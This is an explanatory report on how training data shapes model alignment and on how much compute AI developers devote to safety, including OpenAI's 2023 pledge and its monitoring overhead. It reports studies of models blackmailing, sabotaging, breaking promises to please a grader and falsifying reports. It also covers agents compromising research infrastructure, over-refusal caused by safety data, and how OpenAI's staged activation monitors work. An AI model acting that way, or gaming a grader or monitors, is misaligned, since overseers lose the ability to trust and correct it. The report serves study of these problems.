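The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The first dataset contained about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, with only the transcripts in which the model behaved well. For the second, they told the model to think carefully about its values while writing the answers, then removed that instruction before training. In the "difficult advice" dataset, which used the method described above,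 a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice.

| Training data | Tokens | Average rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers that reason about values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |
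| Difficult advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

Improving the answers helped much more than adding more of them. At about 30 million tokens, adding the reasoning cut the rate from 15 to 3 percent, and nearly tripling the data lowered it by only another 2 points. The difficult advice dataset matched that result with a twenty-eighth of the tokens, but it lost almost all its effect when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answer to fit the constitution. They got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset.

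Training on scenarios close to the test also makes the test less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The amount of data seems to matter more when models are trained on documents. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic articles about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably. Training on a large, well-made set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Models trained on more documents generally did better, although the smaller sets also differed somewhat in content. Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many showed an AI handling a difficult conversation well.

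More varied training data also helped. The researchers took existing reinforcement learning tasks built around harmful requests, added descriptions of tools the model never needed, and made the instructions more varied. Models trained on the altered tasks improved slightly but significantly faster on the agent tests, even though the users' requests were unchanged.

These results come from one company's models and a few families of tests, and a score near zero on the blackmail tests doesn't rule out other kinds of failure. Anthropic has since found new failures by exploring simulated workplaces, such as agents altering records, hiding a code change or mislabelling a transcript.

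### Adding alignment text to pretraining

Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI in the pretraining data affects how a model behaves. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each and varied only the material about AI. One model received about 1 percent extra text in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act well, and another received a similar amount in which they act badly.

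The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. The full set had 4,174 questions. For 2,671 of them, the researchers had generated training documents about similar situations. They held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over to new topics.

On the questions with matching documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model with the good examples. On the held-back questions, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. Filtering out most discussion of AI helped less, lowering the rates to 31 and 22 percent. The bad examples raised the rate to 51 percent on the matching questions and made no difference on the held-back ones. Seeing an AI consider a bad action and reject it apparently helps a model more than seeing no such situations.

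Most of the benefit came with good examples making up far less than 1 percent of the training data. In another version, the researchers added 500 million tokens of good examples and 500 million tokens of ordinary text at the very end of pretraining. After the same post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for a model that had seen ten times as many good examples throughout pretraining. Each full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, so the last billion tokens would have taken about 36 GPU-hours. This estimate excludes the compute other models used to write the documents.

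The effect persisted after post-training. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. But the models were small, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The study supports adding a small amount of carefully chosen text, but it doesn't show whether larger models need more.

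### Small datasets with broad effects

A small dataset can also do broad damage. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, saying, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was just as insecure, so the model had apparently generalized from the bad intent implied by the original examples.

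This effect is called emergent misalignment, and because of it, the number of safety examples is a poor predictor of how safe a model will be. A few thousand bad examples hidden in a coding dataset could matter more than 100,000 refusals elsewhere. Tice and colleagues tested whether their alignment text protected models against emergent misalignment and found that it didn't.

Refusals can spread in a similar way. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, a 2026 study, trained five language models on refusals alone. The models learned to refuse nearly all harmful requests within a few steps, but three of them were also refusing more than 80 percent of harmless requests by the tenth step, and the other two were by the thirtieth.

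Mixing in helpful answers restored some of the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the best mixture depended on the model. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) found that a model called ALLaM refused 94.7 percent of harmful requests and 28.1 percent of harmless ones when refusals made up 30 percent of the data. At 5 percent refusals, it refused 92.4 percent of harmful requests and 17.7 percent of harmless ones, so most of the additional refusals added little safety. Another model, Fanar, refused only 79 percent of harmful requests at the 5 percent setting and needed a larger share of refusals. The study didn't fully equalise the amount of training between mixtures, so the comparison is approximate.

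*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model whose developers increased only the safety data. They expanded their set of harmful prompts from 50 to 465, which produced 1,539 refusal examples. General data fell from about 49 to 10.6 percent of the mixture, and the model refused harmless requests nearly twice as often. The developers tested only 34 harmless prompts, but the result fits the Arabic study. A developer that adds refusals may also need to add ordinary helpful answers.

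### What later training does to values

Pachocki warns that enough training on hard objectives can weaken the effect of value training. He also says future AI systems must keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. An experiment on OpenAI's o3 suggests capability training can work against this consistency.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied four versions of o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, to see whether the model increasingly did whatever it thought its grader would reward. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

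A grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so ordinary behaviour can't show which of them a model is following. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the model to hold opposite beliefs. One copy learned from synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

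The early version of o3 broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points during the run. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts. The researchers saw the same pattern in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

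They also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each of the four versions, with different beliefs, and ran them on 14 coding tests. On average, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, though this trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

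The experiment shows capability training strengthening a motive that competes with a model's values. It doesn't show reinforcement learning weakening existing values, because the run had no safety training. The competing motive could make additional value training less useful, since a model that guesses what the grader will reward earns the same reward as one that cares about honesty. More examples scored the same way may only teach the model to guess better.

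Other evidence is more reassuring. Kutasov and colleagues gave some copies of a smaller Claude model the constitution documents, then put all the copies through reinforcement learning. The copies with the documents stayed ahead, but the training rewarded harmlessness, so it was an easier test than a long run on mathematics or code would have been. Tice and colleagues found that their models' better conduct persisted through further training on harmless tasks, but they didn't try reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

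Safety benchmark scores have both fallen and risen in the training that follows supervised fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 93.1 on safety after fine-tuning, 87.2 after preference training and 85.5 after reinforcement learning, even though 15 percent of the preference prompts concerned safety. The large Olmo 3 Think rose from 64.8 after fine-tuning to 68.8 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then to 83.6 when its developers extended the run to 2,300 steps, with no safety category in the data. So capability training doesn't always lower safety scores. But a model that behaves well only because it expects to be graded would also score well on these benchmarks.

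### The alignment tax

InstructGPT was an early example of the alignment tax. After RLHF, it did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning shrank these drops. The model then beat GPT-3 on a test of common-sense sentence completion but still trailed it on reading comprehension and translation.

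The developers of Olmo 3 measured how safety data affected capabilities in small trial runs on an earlier model. They started from a base mixture of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 from one category at a time. Adding safety data raised the average score on nine capability tests from 39.2 to 40.9 for the reasoning model, but lowered the average on eight tests from 29.0 to 27.0 for the ordinary chat model.

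The base mixtures probably explain much of the difference. The reasoning model's mixture consisted of reasoning problems, so almost any conversational data added something new. With safety data added, the model's score for open-ended chat rose from 19 to 33 and its score for following precise instructions from 35.7 to 40.9, while one of its coding scores fell from 35.4 to 31.7. The chat model's mixture already contained plenty of conversation. That model's coding score fell from 23.2 to 14.0 when the developers added safety data, but almost as far, to 14.6, when they added instruction-following data. Some of the decline after adding safety data therefore comes from giving one kind of example a larger share of the mixture, which isn't specific to safety.

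Tice and colleagues found that models trained on alignment text scored lower on average across seven capability tests than an ordinary model, which averaged 49 percent. Models trained on alignment text throughout pretraining averaged 45 percent. Those trained on a tenth as much, near the end, averaged 47 percent, though they did slightly better than the ordinary model at grade-school mathematics. There was only one run of each kind, so chance could account for part of these differences.

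Average capability scores also don't measure needless refusals. The Brazilian model refused more harmless questions, which would have made it less useful even if its mathematics score had not dropped. Its developers responded by testing six mixtures with 10 to 60 percent general data, keeping the number of refusal examples fixed.

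## Did OpenAI deliver the 20 percent of compute it promised to safety?

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to the problem of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to lead the work and closed it ten months later. People familiar with the team say it received far less than 20 percent. Whether OpenAI has broken the promise is less clear, because the compute could also go to other teams and OpenAI has until July 2027 to provide it.

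### The terms of July 2023

OpenAI made the promise twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team led by its then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. OpenAI first says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". It later adds that the compute will be used "over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It calls the team its chief bet in basic research but expects many teams to contribute.

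The plan depended on a lot of compute. Leike expected RLHF to fail once models did work that people couldn't judge. The team therefore wanted to build an AI roughly as good as a human at alignment research, then run it at very large scale. Leike told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the 20 percent figure had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that a much larger one might have made people doubt the company could still train leading models.

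Leike also said that "secured" meant everything OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything it had ordered. Filan asked whether the proportion would stay about the same as new compute arrived. Leike didn't promise that it would, saying the team might need much less, or might need a lot more and have to ask for it.

Others understood the promise differently. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which could include future purchases. Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for the 80,000 Hours podcast, told his audience that the project would get over 20 percent of OpenAI's computational resources. He also passed on a listener's worry that a fifth of the compute secured so far might be small compared with later totals. Leike answered that the pledge should be compared with earlier investment in alignment,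 which it increased by much more than a factor of three.

### How the promised share shrinks as compute grows

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and this total grew by a factor of g each year. If OpenAI gave superintelligence alignment a constant 20 units a year, alignment's share after t years would be 20/g^t percent. The table below uses g = 3, which is close to the growth in OpenAI's spending on compute but may not match the growth in its capacity.

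The yearly amount is also unclear. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), a Fortune article, Kahn reported that one person familiar with the team said OpenAI never told the team whether to expect "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years".

| Year, from July | All compute (invented units) | Share if the pledge means 20 units a year | Share if it means 5 units a year |
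|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024–25 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025–26 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 2026–27 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four years | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% |

If total compute only doubled each year, the four-year shares would be 5.3 and 1.3 percent. The four-year shares in the table would rise to 6 and 1.5 percent if the secured compute, counting the purchase orders, was three times what OpenAI was already running.

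Under the table's assumptions, OpenAI could keep its promise in full while spending 2 percent or less of its compute on superintelligence alignment over the four years. It could also use a smaller share of its compute by waiting. Under the smaller reading, it promised 20 units in total, and delivering them all in the final year would take 0.7 percent of that year's compute. But the team's goal was to solve the core technical problems by mid-2027, and compute delivered in the last year would have come too late for most of that research.

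### What the Superalignment team received

OpenAI allocates compute to its teams in a budget that it reassesses every quarter. About half a dozen people familiar with Superalignment told Kahn that the team's allocation never came close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that come up between budget meetings. According to these sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

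The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win it compute. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

OpenAI may have had a good reason to start slowly. In 2023, Leike told Wiblin that he didn't think any existing method was ready to run at scale, and he told Filan that the team, then about 20 people, still had to work out how to use the compute wisely. But the team later asked for chips it didn't get, so a lack of ideas can't fully explain the small allocation. In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the shortage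 held back more ambitious projects.

Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week Sutskever's departure became public. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute," he wrote on X, according to CNN (2024), and he said it was getting harder to do the research. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (2024). In September, Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told the US Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Both men described a shortage on the record, but these statements don't give a percentage.

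OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team after Leike left and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Several safety experts told The Information that separating the team from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a problem all along. The reassigned researchers could have continued working on superintelligence alignment on their new teams, and any compute they used for it would count towards the pledge, so the disbanding alone doesn't show that OpenAI cut the work.

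In April 2026, a New Yorker article about Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a more specific figure. According to Tech Brew's summary, the team got only around 1 to 2 percent of compute, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Farrow and Marantz discussed the article on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

Tech Brew doesn't specify the total or the period behind that percentage. If it means compute at the July 2023 level, the team received 1 or 2 of the 100 units in the table's first year, when it was due 20 or 5 under the two readings of the pledge. If OpenAI's compute instead tripled smoothly over those twelve months, it averaged about 182 units, and 2 percent of that is 3.6, still less than the equal yearly instalment of 5 under the smaller reading.

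The true share could be even smaller because the chips were old. If the percentage is a share of GPU-hours, and the old chips did a third as much work per hour as the rest, 2 percent of GPU-hours would be about 0.7 percent of FLOP.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or equity. Some of them may also have spoken to the New Yorker, so the two reports may not be independent. Still, the reports are consistent with each other and with what Leike and Saunders said publicly. There is good evidence that the team got much less than 20 percent, but the 1 to 2 percent figure is less certain.

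### OpenAI's answer and the original wording

In July 2024, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They cited the original announcement but left out the words "secured to date", so their question described a much larger promise than the one OpenAI had made.

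Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was keeping its promise, NDTV reported. He wrote that OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over several years, and that the commitment was always meant to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team. Altman made the same point on X on August 1, in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, but he wrote only "the computing resources", leaving out "had secured".

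| Who described the pledge | 20 percent of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Five senators, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | AI safety research | Not stated |
| Kwon's reply, 2024 | Computing resources OpenAI had secured | AI safety across the company | Multiple years |
| Altman, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

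OpenAI is right that it never reserved the compute for a single team. A year before the dispute, Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". He suggested that Superalignment might develop methods and that a team good at scaling things up might then use much of the compute. The amount Superalignment received therefore isn't enough to determine whether OpenAI kept its promise. It is still relevant, because Superalignment was OpenAI's main effort on the problem, and a company seriously trying to spend the promised compute would be unlikely to refuse that team's requests.

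OpenAI's claim that the pledge always covered safety in general fits the original text poorly. In 2023 it promised the compute to superintelligence alignment. It described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on other risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias, all of which safety in general would include.

This broader purpose makes the promise much easier to keep. Leike told Filan that probably more than a hundred people at OpenAI, and perhaps hundreds, were now working on the practical side of alignment, including improvements to RLHF for ChatGPT. OpenAI had commercial reasons to do much of this work anyway. If all of it counts as safety, the company could have met part of the pledge without giving more compute to superintelligence alignment.

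Read literally, the original promise requires OpenAI to give superintelligence alignment 20 percent of its mid-2023 compute by July 2027, through whichever teams it chooses. That deadline has not passed, so the company could technically make up for a slow start. But the four-year research plan the compute was meant to support ended when the team did.

Tech Brew includes no reply from OpenAI to the figure of 1 to 2 percent. It quotes Altman as saying that his "vibes" were out of step with much of traditional AI safety, but that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." In these remarks, neither Altman nor the representative said how much compute goes to superintelligence alignment, and "safety-adjacent" is an even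 looser category than the one OpenAI used in 2024.

### Why outsiders couldn't check the pledge

OpenAI announced a percentage without giving the total in chips or GPU-hours. It set no yearly minimum, gave no rules for deciding which projects counted, and named no one outside the company to check. Outsiders would have needed its internal budgets to show that it had broken the promise.

OpenAI could easily have fixed some of this by promising a minimum number of GPU-hours per quarter for a stated list of projects, since it was already dividing compute among its teams every quarter. Publishing that number would have helped competitors estimate OpenAI's total compute, because they knew the promised share was a fifth. But an outside auditor could have seen the number in confidence and reported only whether OpenAI had met it. Leike argued similarly for independent audits of AI systems, telling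 Filan that it is easy to convince yourself of things you have an incentive to believe.

The overhead of about 20 percent that Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* is unrelated to the 2023 pledge, even though the number is the same. Anthropic specified a total and a period when it estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute during one week in July 2026, but that figure describes past use and is not a commitment.

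OpenAI has made another safety commitment that is much easier to check. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research. The pledge is a fixed sum rather than a percentage, and the recipient can confirm whether the money arrived.

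## What share of research compute do developers now say goes to safety?

Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute during one week of July 2026. OpenAI published two detailed accounts of its research that summer, but neither gives an equivalent share. They do show how much extra compute the company uses for monitoring, and what it used its chips for when it restricted work on its strongest model.

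### Anthropic's 6 percent

The estimate comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published on September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. The publication covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute.

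Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic chose to track compute because its allocation shows where a developer is concentrating its efforts and how that changes over time. Anthropic also considers compute one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify, which could make it useful in an agreement to slow down. According to EconoTimes, the company discussed reserving resources for safety work and limiting the share that AI research agents can use.

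The 6 percent is a share of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20. The company estimated that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of the same total. The two shares can overlap, because AI agents can do safety research too.

Safety work must have taken a smaller share of Anthropic's total compute than of its research compute, because the company also serves customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the 2026 accounts of one leading developer, which show that at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Safety work would have taken 4.4 percent of Anthropic's total compute if research and development took 73 percent, and 3 percent if research took only half.

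Anthropic spent about $770 million a week on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Safety's share would be roughly $23 million a week at 3 percent and $34 million at 4.4 percent. The true figure for mid-July was probably somewhat lower, because the company's spending was growing quickly and some of it went to infrastructure other than computing.

Any such share depends heavily on which parts of its training runs the developer counts as safety work. Suppose final runs take 10 percent of research compute, as OpenAI's did in 2024, and reinforcement learning makes up half of each run. Safety work outside those runs takes another 6 percent of research compute. If the developer also counts dedicated value training, and that is 1 percent of each run, the safety share rises to 6.1 percent. If it counts all the reinforcement learning, on the grounds that the graders also reward good conduct,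 the share rises to 11 percent.

Safety's share of effort can also be much larger than its share of compute, because many safety projects need far less compute than training a leading model does. Researchers can study a finished model's internal workings without training a new one, and in Anthropic's experiments a dataset of only 3 million tokens sharply reduced misbehaviour. If a fifth of a hypothetical developer's researchers worked on safety, and each used a quarter as much compute as a colleague working on capabilities, safety would take 5.9 percent of research compute.

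However, some safety research uses a lot of compute, such as training large models with deliberate flaws to see whether overseers can find them, or running many AI agents on alignment problems. A low share could mean that safety researchers don't need more compute, or that they need it and can't get it. Knowing how many of their requests the company turns down would help distinguish the two. OpenAI's Superalignment team complained that its requests were turned down, which a percentage alone would not have revealed.

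### What one week can show

The figure covers only one week, but unless that week was very unusual, safety work used several percent of Anthropic's research compute in mid-2026. One week of data isn't enough to tell whether the share was rising or falling.

Weekly shares can swing because large training runs start and stop. Suppose a developer uses 100 million GPU-hours a week for research, of which 6 million go to safety and 30 million to a final training run. When the run ends, the developer moves its chips to serving customers. Research compute falls to 70 million GPU-hours and the safety share rises from 6 to 8.6 percent, although safety researchers have no more compute than before. If safety researchers use an extra 4 million GPU-hours the following week to test the new model before release, the share reaches 13.5 percent. Averaging over a year would smooth out most of these swings.

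Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor such measures. In late October, EconoTimes was still reporting the July estimate. Kaplan's December disclosure concerns pretraining loss, not the division of compute.

Kaplan was responding to Pachocki's proposal that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Such a rule would require results from safety research but let developers choose how much compute to spend on it.

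*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what a fuller disclosure of compute could contain. The company would log each workload's GPU-hours, chip type, time window and other details, such as who ran it. It would convert the hours to a common unit, because a new chip does much more work in an hour than an old one. Then it would classify the workloads and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method and an error estimate. The totals would include idle compute, such as spare chips and new racks not yet in use.

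Their example, with illustrative figures, divides all of a company's compute as follows:

| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results reused in training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all the "other" research is safety work, it makes up 4 percent of all compute and 5.9 percent of research and development. Counting the misuse classifiers as both safety work and research raises the share of research and development to 11 percent. The example's share happens to be close to Anthropic's, but Dean and Larsen count any research that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's share under that definition could be well below 6 percent if much of its safety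 research also makes models more capable.

### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had greatly expanded the automated monitoring of its models during research. It estimated that the monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, and said that this share varied substantially between workloads.

The system first uses small detectors, called activation classifiers, to inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token. It passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that use progressively more compute. These check the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. For likely violations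 of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This staged design helps reduce compute use. A second model as large as the first would use about as much compute to read every token as the inference itself. OpenAI can instead reserve its compute-intensive investigators for a few suspicious cases, so the overhead depends partly on how often the detectors flag something.

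Before the change, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest, mainly internal use of its strongest models and its largest reinforcement learning runs. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, it extended the requirement to all inference with tools for Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. Expanding coverage increases the total compute used for monitoring even if the overhead stays at 20 percent.

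The share of OpenAI's research compute used for monitoring depends on how much of that compute the system covers. If monitored inference makes up a fraction m of research compute before OpenAI adds the monitors, monitoring takes 0.2m/(1 + 0.2m) of the new total. OpenAI does not give m in these publications, so the table uses invented values.

| Monitored inference as a share of research compute, before monitoring | Monitoring as a share of research compute, after it is added |
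|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

Even in the last row, where the system monitors everything, the share is a sixth rather than a fifth, because the monitors' own compute adds to the total.

In a reinforcement learning run, the overhead applies to the inference that generates the model's attempts. By the approximations used earlier, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes another 6. Monitoring adds 20 percent of the 2, or 0.4, which is 5 percent of the 8 FLOP the run would otherwise use. The percentage would be higher in GPU-hours, because chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training. If generation took half of a run's GPU-hours, monitoring would add 10 percent.

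Some press coverage blurred this distinction. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* correctly reports the overhead as relative to the monitored workloads, but in the next sentence describes it as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, doesn't say what the 20% is a share of, though the article quotes OpenAI's wording. Someone who read only the headline could easily conclude that OpenAI spends a fifth of its compute on safety.

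Monitoring also differs from value training because it doesn't directly change a model's aims. If a monitor catches a model copying data without authorization, staff can stop the run, but the model's aims change only if the developer uses what the monitor caught to improve later training. A developer might even spend heavily on monitoring because it doubts how well its value training has worked.

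OpenAI's 20 percent and Anthropic's 6 percent therefore can't be used to rank the two companies. Suppose each spends 6 percent of its research compute on safety experiments, but one also monitors inference that makes up 30 percent of its research compute. If that company counts the monitors as safety work, its safety share rises to 11.3 percent. If it treats them as an ordinary running cost, like electricity or network security, the share falls to 5.7 percent.

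OpenAI gave no amount for alignment research itself in the August announcement. It said it was continuing "to invest aggressively" in that research and increasing the coverage of its evaluations. It also said it was moving safety and alignment workloads into its new secure environments before other work. This gave safety researchers priority while many other workloads were on hold, but it doesn't show how much compute they received.

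### Where the chips went when OpenAI restricted Astra

OpenAI restricted one kind of work in the summer of 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, shows how the company's reinforcement learning compute changed over several weeks, which is rare evidence of how such a restriction affects compute.

On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for training. It later restored the service with many more restrictions. Reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their experiments to run in the new environment. During this period, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Other research continued where teams could meet the new standards.

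On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. According to The Next Web, OpenAI uses this category for models that can independently find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems. OpenAI responded with isolated testing environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, and better protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). Work on Astra could continue only in the more secure environments.

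In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the fall. Together, these percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in the workloads OpenAI analysed:

| Chips allocated, with the earlier total set to 100 | Before the August 7 restrictions | The following week |
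|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other model classes | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI says the pattern fits what researchers have described and is consistent with teams moving some training and experiments to models outside the restrictions. A developer pays for most of its chips whether or not it uses them, and its researchers usually want to run more experiments than they can, so when a restriction frees some chips, other teams have good reason to ask for them.

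Astra's allocation fell by more than half in a week, so the restrictions achieved a good deal if their purpose was to limit work on a potentially dangerous model. They barely reduced the total amount of reinforcement learning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the data as a test of how much such limits can do when the company imposing them wants them to succeed. It contrasts this with Pachocki's call for the whole industry to slow down.

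The data offer little support for the idea that restricting capability work moves compute into safety, but they are incomplete. OpenAI sorted the chips by class of model, not by the purpose of the work, so some of the increase for other models may have gone to safety research. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the compute for Astra-class experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. Part of the later drop in Astra-class compute may therefore have been safety testing that had finished or had to wait for a secure environment.

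The period was also short. In a week, a team can more easily restart an existing experiment on a different model than design a new alignment project. Over several months, OpenAI could have hired more safety researchers or planned larger experiments for them. The figures also cover only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, so they would exclude any chips that moved to pretraining, customers or other research.

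Restricting one model does not by itself direct the freed compute to safety. Astra-class models stopped using about 15 of every 100 chips in these workloads. A rule assigning those chips to alignment research would have raised that research's share by up to 15 percentage points, but OpenAI restricted where Astra could run and left teams to find other uses for the capacity. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover how best to use compute affected by new controls.

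Other companies could expect similar substitution. In a filing that Gan cites, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which it can shift between building models, serving customers and its own internal needs. It adds that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had. But chips aren't perfectly interchangeable, and Anthropic warns in the same filing that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly.

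Freed compute is also likely to go to customers. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative example, a deliberate slowdown cuts capabilities research, including customer use that feeds back into training, from 66 to 20 percent of all compute. The share that serves customers rises to 51 percent, absorbing most of the freed compute. A developer could therefore sharply reduce its capabilities research and still add little to safety research, although safety's share of the remaining research compute would rise.

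### Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and Chinese developers

It is unclear whether the other large developers have published anything comparable to Anthropic's estimate. Outsiders know more about their total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. These totals cover research, training and inference. Calculating safety's share of them would also require knowing how much compute went to safety.

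Figures from Chinese developers don't show safety's share of research compute either. DeepSeek's GPU-hours for V3 can't be used to calculate it because they leave out earlier experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending, but calculating a share from it would also require knowing how much each company spent on safety.

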